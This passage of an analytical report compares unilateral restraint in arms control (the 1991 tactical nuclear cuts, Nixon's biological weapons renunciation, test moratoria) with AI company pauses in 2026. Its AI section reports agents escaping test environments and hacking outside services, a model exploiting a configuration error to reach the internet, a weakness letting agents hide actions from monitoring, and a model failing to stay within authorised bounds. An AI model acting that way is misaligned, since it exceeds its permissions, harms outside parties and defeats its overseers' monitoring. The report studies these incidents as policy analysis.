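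The lesson is plausible, since a government that has just finished rebuilding its forces has fewer unfinished projects to sacrifice and fewer officials with a reason to defend them. But the evidence for it is thin. The study covers three cases, by its own account too few for firm generalisations, and leaves unclear how far the state of weapons programmes influenced the 1991 initiatives. Soviet politics, the Soviet economy and the American president had also changed since 1985. The third case, President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, concerned weapons for which the United States had little strategic use. That fits the simpler rule that governments are most willing to give up what they need least.

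If the lesson holds, the prospects for nuclear restraint are discouraging now. Bidgood and Revill note that the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. They expect better opportunities only when money and political support for those programmes level off.

### How many weapons went

The American figures are the most reliable. According to Koch, the US stockpile, including inactive warheads, fell 49 percent, from 21,392 in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. No other cut was as large in so short a time. The weapons destroyed included about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 missile warheads from Europe, and another 400 of these weapons from the United States.

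Koch, who worked on the initiatives, attributes most of the reductions of those years to them. But the stockpile figure covers more than tactical weapons. Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher whose estimates Corin reports, put the American tactical arsenal at 7,165 weapons in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. Even if that whole reduction of about 5,500 had happened by the end of 1994, it would explain only about half of the fall in the stockpile. The rest must have been strategic warheads, some of which the initiatives helped to retire, or tactical ones that Handler did not count.

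Handler could estimate the 1991 Soviet tactical arsenal only to within a range of 15,000 to 21,700 weapons, a gap nearly as large as the whole American tactical arsenal at the time. He put the Russian total in 2001 at 3,590.

Corin says that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service on both sides, and Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000. Handler's estimates imply a fall of between about 16,900 and 23,600. Corin's figure matches the low end of that range, which assumes the smallest starting arsenal. Sokov and Potter start from a Soviet arsenal of almost 22,000 and were writing about fifteen years later, when both sides had cut further.

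The remaining weapons were also kept in fewer places. Russia had withdrawn all its tactical weapons from other countries by the spring of 1992, and the United States had removed its own from South Korea by that July. Between 1985 and 2001, the number of American nuclear storage sites worldwide fell from 164 to 22.

Sceptics think most of this would have happened without the initiatives. The United States had already retired several tactical weapons before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to destroy were going to become obsolete anyway. Gorbachev also promised to go 1,000 warheads below the START limit of 6,000, but Koch notes that the Soviet Union could not have maintained 6,000 in any case.

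They are probably right about many of the weapons but less so about the timing. Arbatov's argument concerns warheads wearing out in Russian hands over years, whereas the danger in 1991 was that some would end up in the wrong hands within months. But even on timing, the effect is easy to exaggerate. Corin points out that by early 1991 the Soviet military had already withdrawn its tactical weapons from every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Sokov and Potter say the withdrawal was still incomplete when Bush spoke.

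### The dispute over compliance

The initiatives had no common text, no agreed starting count and no inspections. At first the two governments sent each other detailed progress reports, but the Russian reports became less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. From 1997 the two sides shared their percentage cuts through a council of NATO and Russia, until Russia's quarrel with NATO over the 1999 Kosovo war ended that too.

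The two sides at first understood "central storage" differently. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the bases where ships, aircraft and missiles were stationed. The Russian military counted any depot under the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Defence Ministry that looks after nuclear warheads. Some of those depots were on naval bases, next to ships that could carry the weapons. Russia could therefore say it had kept its promise, while the Americans saw warheads stored where a crew could load them quickly. The two governments had not agreed on a definition, so neither could prove a violation.

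The missing baseline also made the size of the cuts uncertain. Russia has said since 2004 that it has cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent, which would leave 3,750 if it started with 15,000 and 5,425 if it started with 21,700. Nobody outside the Russian government knows which is closer. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's promises, if carried out, would destroy almost 75 percent of the Soviet tactical arsenal, according to the document reproduced by the Center for History and New Media. A Russian general later said that his country had promised only 64 percent.

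The American figures are also puzzling. Handler believed the United States had promised to destroy all 850 of its warheads for the short-range Lance missile, but government documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

Russian officials have also changed their account of whether the promises still count, as Corin and Sokov and Potter record:

| When | What Russian officials said |
|---|---|
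| 2000 | Russia had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives |
| Spring 2004 | The work was "almost complete", and money and technical capacity were slowing it down |
| October 2004 | The initiatives were a goodwill gesture, and Russia was not bound by them |
| 2007 | Russia had destroyed its warheads for ground-launched weapons, and could put tactical weapons back on ships if necessary |
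| February 2018 | The initiatives were not legally binding but remained "fully relevant" |

Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia most likely finished its promised reductions, about four years after the United States, which finished in 2003 rather than in 1998 as planned. In their view, Russia's 2004 disavowal changed the tone of its policy, but the reductions continued. Koch says only that the extent of Russian implementation remains uncertain. In 2018 she found that Russian officials still denied the initiatives were even politically binding, and that many reportedly saw the promises as an unpleasant reminder of a time when their country was weak.

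Either side could reverse course without telling the other, or develop new kinds of tactical weapon that the pledges did not mention. Russia has since built missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and some of their bases have nuclear storage. In 2018 Sokov and Potter saw no reason to think that the missiles on those bases carried nuclear warheads, but a rival could not rule it out. A breakout is therefore harder to detect, because the launchers are already in place for conventional use.

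### Whether to turn the pledges into a treaty

Sokov and Potter write that Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, and that the United States was not ready to do so. Koch's detailed account of Gorbachev's speech lists proposals on tactical weapons but no such treaty, so he may have proposed it elsewhere. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after the speech.

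Beginning with a treaty risked taking too long. START had taken more than a decade from the first negotiations to the signing, and in 1991 thousands of warheads had to be secured in the Soviet Union, which was falling apart. Negotiating might also have slowed the cuts, because either side could have kept unwanted weapons to trade away.

After 1992 there was no longer any hurry, and the case for a treaty was stronger. A treaty could have defined central storage, fixed a starting count and provided for inspections, and it would normally have required a government to give notice before leaving. The two sides later quarrelled about these things or lacked them. But both militaries would have had to reveal how many weapons they had and where they kept them, which the initiatives had not required. Russia would probably also have reopened the question of American bombs in Europe, and the treaty would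 have needed the Senate's approval.

A treaty probably would not have lasted longer. Sokov and Potter argue that the reductions survived changes in the political climate even though the promises behind them were not legally binding. START II was signed but never took effect, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. But a treaty with inspections gives each side information about the other's arsenal that remains useful after the treaty ends. There is still no binding limit on American or Russian tactical weapons, and outsiders have to guess how many Russia has.

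The United States tried the informal approach twice more. In November 2001 President George W. Bush, citing his father's initiatives, offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement. President Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a binding treaty, and the two signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 President Barack Obama suggested lowering the New START limit by a joint declaration, which would not have needed Senate approval, but Russia refused. Sokov and Potter expect the main resistance to any new informal initiatives to come from Russia, which prefers legally binding agreements, although Americans' main doubt about them has been whether Russia complies.

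## From matched restraint to a signed treaty: how often and how

Codification means turning restraint that states already practise into a signed, legally binding text. Washington and Moscow matched each other's cuts in tactical nuclear weapons within days in 1991, but 35 years later no treaty limits those weapons. A government can have good reasons to match a rival's restraint but refuse to sign a text about it, or the reverse.

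One reason to sign a treaty is that it can expose cheating sooner. In the repeated game described earlier, quicker detection lowered the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain restraint from roughly 0.8 to 0.5. Inspectors can therefore sustain restraint when the chance is between those two figures. Below 0.5, restraint fails even with inspectors. Above 0.8, it holds without them, and a treaty mostly adds the trouble of ratification. A treaty can also settle what the terms mean and allow other countries to join, two benefits the game leaves out.

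### Eight first moves

The table covers eight first moves by Washington or Moscow. The years run from the first move to the signing of a treaty, unless the entry gives another end point.

| Case | First move | Matched? | Checking | Treaty? | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | Soviet halt, March 1958 | Yes, by the United States and Britain from November 1958 | National technical means; nobody built the proposed control posts | None during the pause; partial test ban in 1963 | About 5 |
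| Kennedy's test halt | American halt to atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Yes, without a formal Soviet announcement | National technical means | Partial test ban, August 1963 | Eight weeks |
| Biological weapons | American renunciation, November 1969 | Only on paper | Soviet minister invited to one converted American site; no inspections under the treaty | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 2.5 |
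| Nuclear test halt, 1985–87 | Soviet halt, August 1985 | No | American seismometers near the main Soviet test site | No new treaty; two from the 1970s ratified in 1990 | About 5, to ratification |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | American withdrawals, September 1991 | Yes, in eight days | National technical means and voluntary reports | None on tactical weapons; START II, on strategic ones, never took effect | – |
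| Nuclear test halt since 1991 | Soviet halt, October 1991 | Yes, by the United States from October 1992 | National technical means | Comprehensive test ban, 1996, not in force | About 5 |
| Anti-satellite tests | American pledge, 2022 | Not by Russia or China | National technical means | None; one UN resolution | – |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Russian moratorium, February 2019 | No | Russian offer of mutual inspections, not taken up | None; Russia ended the moratorium in 2025 | – |

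Matching was a poor predictor of a treaty. The rival genuinely matched the first move in four of the eight cases, but only Kennedy's halt led directly to a treaty that entered into force. The other new treaty that entered into force, the ban on biological weapons, followed a first move that the Soviet Union only pretended to match.

The success rate depends on how one counts. A strict count includes only those two treaties, or two of the eight cases. A generous count reaches six by adding the 1990 ratifications, START II, the 1996 test ban and the 1958–61 pause, which helped prepare the 1963 treaty.

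Eight cases are too few to establish the success rate, even if everyone agreed on the count. Two successes in a random sample of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. These cases are hand-picked and not all independent. Four concern nuclear tests, and two rows partly describe the same exchange, because Gorbachev's test halt of October 1991 was part of his answer to Bush. Historians are also more likely to remember a first move that received an answer, so the real rate is probably lower than a list of famous cases suggests.

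### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all biological weapons (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He limited American work to defence, such as immunisation, and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of its stocks. For chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would never use them first.

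He also endorsed a draft treaty against biological weapons that Britain had presented in August and that only Canada had supported. Britain had suggested dealing with biological weapons first because they might be easier to ban than chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both.

Nixon gave up little that his armed forces wanted when he renounced biological weapons. As Bidgood and Revill recount, his scientific advisers concluded that the weapons acted slowly, were unpredictable and deteriorated in storage. American field tests had suggested that a large attack could work, but the country already had a more reliable deterrent in its nuclear weapons. At a meeting a week before the announcement, the National Security Council judged the retaliatory value of biological weapons "not great" and wanted to keep chemical weapons.

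The government was also under pressure from about 5,000 scientists who had signed a petition against its chemical and biological policies, and from other countries that were criticising its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons answered some of the criticism and left the chemical arsenal intact. Nixon seems to have cared little about the treaty that followed. He was dismissive of it in private and did not mention the renunciation in his memoirs.

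Nixon's government nevertheless carried out the decision thoroughly. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered an annual review of American biological research. The government began destroying its stocks in July 1971, with wide press coverage. It also published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, and he accepted.

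In August 1970 American diplomats at the disarmament conference in Geneva noticed signs that Moscow might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. Moscow had submitted its own draft by the following March, and on 5 August 1971 the two superpowers presented identical texts, which were considerably weaker than the earlier British draft. Both were more interested in the nuclear talks, which they hoped the agreement would help. The texts led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

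Bidgood and Revill think that the renunciation helped to bring about the Soviet shift, though nobody expected a treaty when Nixon spoke. This is plausible because the American announcement put a superpower behind a draft that had almost no support. But Moscow had its own reasons for wanting better relations with Washington, including its quarrel with China and the cost of the arms race.

### The Soviet programme that grew under the ban

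While its diplomats were negotiating the ban, the Soviet government was planning a much larger biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, so the Soviet leadership may have made it before the United States had destroyed any of its biological weapons.

In earlier decades, Soviet and American scientists had exposed germs to chemicals or radiation and bred the most dangerous survivors. Some of this work aimed at resistance to antibiotics, as the weapons researcher Milton Leitenberg testified in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The new programme would use the emerging tools of genetic engineering to change germs more directly. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the research. Its project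 code-named Ferment developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, developed weapons against animals and crops. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, no other country's programme came close in size or sophistication.

Some of the reasons had nothing to do with the United States. Soviet biology was well behind Western biology, and Zilinskas argues that scientists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering partly to get the new methods into their laboratories. If so, no American gesture could have removed that motive. This explanation is tentative because the official documents remain secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's scientists and managers, who were not cleared to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

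The United States may also have undermined its own signal. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which suggests that American intelligence operatives spread false stories that secret US work had continued after 1969. Soviet officials apparently believed them and produced more of an anthrax weapon in response. The stories may have been persuading Moscow that the conversion of an American facility was a sham while another part of the US government was offering to show it to a Soviet minister. A senior Russian academic later told researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did.

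The convention provided for no inspections, and inspectors would have struggled anyway because much of the same work can serve either a vaccine or a weapon. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), the programme's first major defector, the director of one of its main research institutes, left in October 1989. Western governments may have had suspicions before then, but it took 17 years for someone that senior to tell them about it. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme and admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention. Under his successor, Vladimir Putin, senior officials again said it had been purely defensive.

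The convention therefore did not make cheating quicker to detect, and faster detection was the only thing in the repeated game that could have changed a government's incentives. The United States could accept this because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In Jervis's terms, it could survive being cheated, and Nixon's advisers had effectively said so in 1969 when they judged that the country did not need biological weapons of its own.

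### The test halt that outlasted its deadline

The United States matched Gorbachev's second halt to nuclear testing, which he announced in October 1991, but not his first. Yeltsin extended the second halt. Bidgood and Revill cite von Hippel's view that it prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill stopping US tests for a year. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The United States has not tested since, and its halt had lasted more than 33 years when Bidgood and Revill published their study in March 2026.

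This time Congress was willing to act despite a reluctant president. The rival's response to a first mover may therefore come from a different branch of government than the one the first mover addressed.

Four years after the American halt began, negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it, but as Burr and Montford noted, the United States and other major powers had not ratified it by 2003. The treaty has never entered into force. Tong Zhao, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the joint work on measuring explosions, which Reagan had proposed, helped lead to the American halt and the comprehensive ban. The joint work did come first, but the Soviet halt influenced Congress more directly.

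### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight to a satellite. Debris from such a test can damage other spacecraft. The promise did not cover owning the missiles, testing them without hitting anything, or using other kinds of anti-satellite weapons.

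States discussed the idea in Geneva and New York, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 77/41, which is a recommendation, not a treaty. Sarah Erickson, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the discussions gave other countries a share in the authorship. A group of 54 companies from 17 countries also supported the commitment. In 2025 Italy proposed that states consider making it legally binding.

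Russia and China responded negatively. Russia was promoting a different pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in outer space, and had presented it to the General Assembly every year since 2014. Two more states joined the Russian pledge in 2025, while the American pledge had been the subject of only one resolution. Erickson recommends repeating the resolution and asking states to report on their compliance. Zhao thinks the main problem is that the idea came from Washington, and wants countries outside the rival blocs, particularly poorer ones, to take it over. Britain's 1969 draft on biological weapons is a partial precedent, although Britain was an American ally and the superpowers rewrote its text.

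### From treaty back to pledge

Russia's missile moratorium went in the opposite direction, from a treaty to an informal limit. On 2 February 2019, the day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles on land in any region until American ones appeared there. He wrote to several dozen leaders about the moratorium that September, and in October 2020 he offered mutual inspections.

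Washington had accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a missile known as the 9M729. Russia had shown the missile to foreign representatives in January 2019, but most NATO governments ignored the event. An official who believed the accusation would have put almost no value on Russia's promise to refrain from something it was already doing. The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025 and stationed a new missile, the Oreshnik, in Belarus that December. Dmitry Stefanovich, who defends the moratorium, acknowledges that critics can attribute the small number of Russian deployments to a lack of missiles.

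In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. A month after it expired, Stefanovich wrote that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally. Inspectors used to check compliance, but now either country can abandon the limits.

### What the conversions had in common

The treaties of 1963 and 1972 both grew out of earlier proposals. American officials had written most of the partial test ban the year before Kennedy's speech, and a British draft of a biological weapons ban existed before Nixon spoke. Nobody had a comparable draft on tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, when the governments had only weeks to act.

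Both treaties were also narrow, because the negotiators left out what the armed forces most wanted to keep. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and the 1972 convention left chemical weapons to another treaty two decades later. These omissions made the treaties easier to agree on but less valuable. The governments also avoided the argument over inspectors, because the United States could detect atmospheric tests by itself and neither superpower cared enough about biological weapons to insist on checking.

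A less obvious shared feature is that the superpowers worried about other countries acquiring the weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and in 1964 the CIA warned that even many less developed countries could easily acquire some biological or chemical weapons. Burr and Montford describe how Kennedy and his advisers hoped that a test ban treaty would put pressure on China, which was developing its first bomb. A treaty that every country could sign might do that, whereas a halt by the existing nuclear powers could not. The hope was only partly justified, since China and France refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. It still gave the superpowers a reason to want a treaty as well as their own restraint.

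These features help but do not guarantee a treaty. The anti-satellite pledge is very narrow, and other countries can track the debris from a violation, but no rival wants the same limit.

### How restraint can remove the pressure for a treaty

Informal restraint can make a treaty less likely by solving the most urgent part of the problem, as the cuts of 1991–92 did. Twenty years later, in *Unfinished Business* (2011), three former American defence officials, Klotz, Koch and Miller, were still asking both governments to tell each other how they had carried out the cuts.

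By then a treaty had also become harder to negotiate. In 1991 the Soviet tactical arsenal was two to three times as large as the American one. Klotz and colleagues quote unofficial estimates of 3,800 operational Russian warheads and 500 American ones, a ratio of more than seven to one. The two ratios come from different counts, so the trend is only approximate. But equal limits would now require Russia to make most of the cuts, and it has little reason to accept them.

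A halt can also last so long that a treaty seems unnecessary. India and Pakistan have refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a binding agreement. Rabia Akhtar, who also contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, values such steps because they buy time, but doubts that they necessarily lead to negotiated agreements. A US senator who opposes the comprehensive test ban can point out that the United States has managed without ratifying it since 1996.

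The superpowers resumed testing and exploded more than 200 nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962, and public alarm about fallout grew. The return to testing may have done more to bring about the partial test ban of 1963 than the pause had, but the Cuban missile crisis came in between, and its effect can't be separated from that of the tests.

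## Restraint on AI so far: company pauses and government statements

AI companies stopped or slowed some of their work several times in 2026, mostly after their own accidents. None is known to have stopped because a rival had. A company that pauses to repair a fault can restart once the repair is done, whether or not others respond. But if it holds back to persuade others to do the same, it fails when nobody follows, even if its own work becomes safer.

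The table separates these two purposes and covers the questions that mattered in the nuclear cases. It leaves out the White House accord and the US–China dialogue because they were joint undertakings, not first moves.

| Case | Meant to draw a reply? | Announced beforehand? | Could outsiders see it? | Did a rival match it? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause alone | Partly | Yes, in a published policy | The promise, but not all of the conduct | OpenAI had a similar rule | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
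| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | No | In part | Only through company statements | No | OpenAI restarted in stages |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | No | Apparently not | Only through company statements | No | After several weeks |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | No | No | Only through company statements | No | After 11 days, which OpenAI disclosed 22 days later |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Open-ended |
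| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part | By OpenAI, in part | Continuing |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 | Yes | Yes, by the United States | No | By China, in 2024 | Still in place |

### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had also promised to stop development if it could not provide those safeguards, but it dropped this promise in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

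The new condition resembles Jervis's point about being able to survive others' cheating. A company that is well ahead can stop for a few months and still be ahead if nobody follows. But only one company can be well ahead at a time, so if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to stop. Its lead would then shrink while it waited, until the condition no longer applied.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI had committed to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities.

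### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

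OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 7 August it had concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level. It stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard, so the rule in the framework led to a partial halt.

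The company had told Axios earlier that month that it was pausing some work (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It did not describe the two-week pause until 18 August, and then in the past tense. By its own later account, it restarted the largest run on 28 August. AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed the pause, because smaller training runs and product work continued and presumably kept its data centres busy. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole effort as publicity.

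OpenAI did not aim the pause at a rival, but it hinted at a wider purpose. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to build tools for "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". He did not announce a next step or name anyone who should join, so his remark was weaker than the open invitation that Osgood recommended. OpenAI also said in *Pacing our model development* that the aim is "not to stop progress".

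In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

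OpenAI did not say that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have believed that it was still holding back, and a rival that had paused in response would have stayed paused while OpenAI trained. OpenAI had not promised anyone notice. But even Eisenhower, when he let the nuclear test moratorium lapse in 1959, promised to announce any new tests in advance. A company that wanted rivals to match its pause would have to promise at least as much.

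Outside reviewers had some access but could not settle the matter either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

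### Models held back and work stopped elsewhere

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

A cancelled release is much easier to see than a paused training run, because customers know whether they can use a model. But it restrains a company less, because the company can still use the model internally, including to write code and run experiments for its successor. Rivals could therefore all delay their releases and still race. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a related point from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that the companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, and that the recent acceleration shows up only when those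 are counted.

Anthropic had also stopped some work over the summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

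OpenAI and Anthropic restrained similar kinds of training at around the same time, but their restraint was not reciprocal. Each company was responding to its own accident, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. They also ended their restraint separately, as each became satisfied that its own systems were safe enough.

### The call to pace the frontier

After the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Forlini writes that several top safety experts signed its call for countries to coordinate the pace of development. The signatories evidently meant the United States and China. They could not slow their employers' work by themselves, but they gave the idea a name, "pacing", which OpenAI was using by 18 August.

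On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He considered today's models worth studying, so an extra year or two could now make a large difference.

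By pacing he did not mean a halt in training. He meant that companies should take long enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
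3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and also promised to admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not limit the race to develop those capabilities inside the laboratories.

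Mark Zuckerberg disagreed a few days after the essay, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back without waiting for others, but not that every company would, or that any would do so for long if its rivals pressed ahead. By November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was publicly warning about the loss of human control.

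The American and Chinese governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei's terms help to explain the Chinese reaction. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. To Beijing, this could look like an offer to stop the race while the United States is ahead. Reagan had objected to Gorbachev's test halt for much the same reason. The chip restrictions protect the side that slows down first from being overtaken, but they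 also give the other side less reason to accept a slowdown.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is the company move that most resembles Osgood's strategy. Anthropic announced it in advance, acted without waiting for a reply and hoped that others would follow. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers employee-level access. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticise the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He thought that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with documents, but he preferred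 the arrangement to none.

OpenAI promised within hours to match the move, but it took nine weeks to act and then kept the promise only in part. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped they would lead to it.

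Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, which could later make a limit on training more believable, but their presence does not slow development. Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still measuring how much Anthropic had sped up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before the company committed to them.

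The study did give outsiders a way to compare Anthropic's conduct with its policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own assessment. The company still decides how to respond to crossing the threshold, but it now has to explain that decision to people who have seen some of the evidence.

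Amodei (2026) presents a theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of how one company's restraint spreads to others. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practices, and that customers and the press can have a similar influence. He calls this a race to the top.

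The mechanism is plausible for evaluators, published risk reports and safety research, which burden a company relatively little and may help it to hire. It is less likely to work for slower training, because the company may lose customers, as well as researchers who want to work on the best models. Amodei himself writes that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay he calls for a law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, sets a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and paces frontier development. He says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. If Congress adopted it, voluntary restraint would become law in one country without a treaty.

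### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They did not agree to limit what they train, and no court can enforce the accord.

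One advantage of the accord over the earlier pledges is that all the companies signed the same text. Meta joined two weeks after Zuckerberg questioned the need for a common slowdown, and he could do so without contradicting himself because the accord did not require one. But a common text can set a lower standard than its most ambitious member had already offered. OpenAI presented its November agreements with assessors as keeping its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspected that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger promise to the accord.

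### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to parallel restraint on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, an issue that has little to do with frontier models. The United States committed in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024.

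China reciprocated about two years after the American commitment, without a treaty or inspections. The commitments probably required little sacrifice from either side, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, and both could give up the option without changing any weapon. In 1969 and 1991, governments also found it easiest to renounce what they needed least.

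Neither state can check the other's compliance, because the software that supports nuclear command is among states' most closely guarded secrets. It is also unclear what counts as human control. A president who has a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, even if there is no time to question it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

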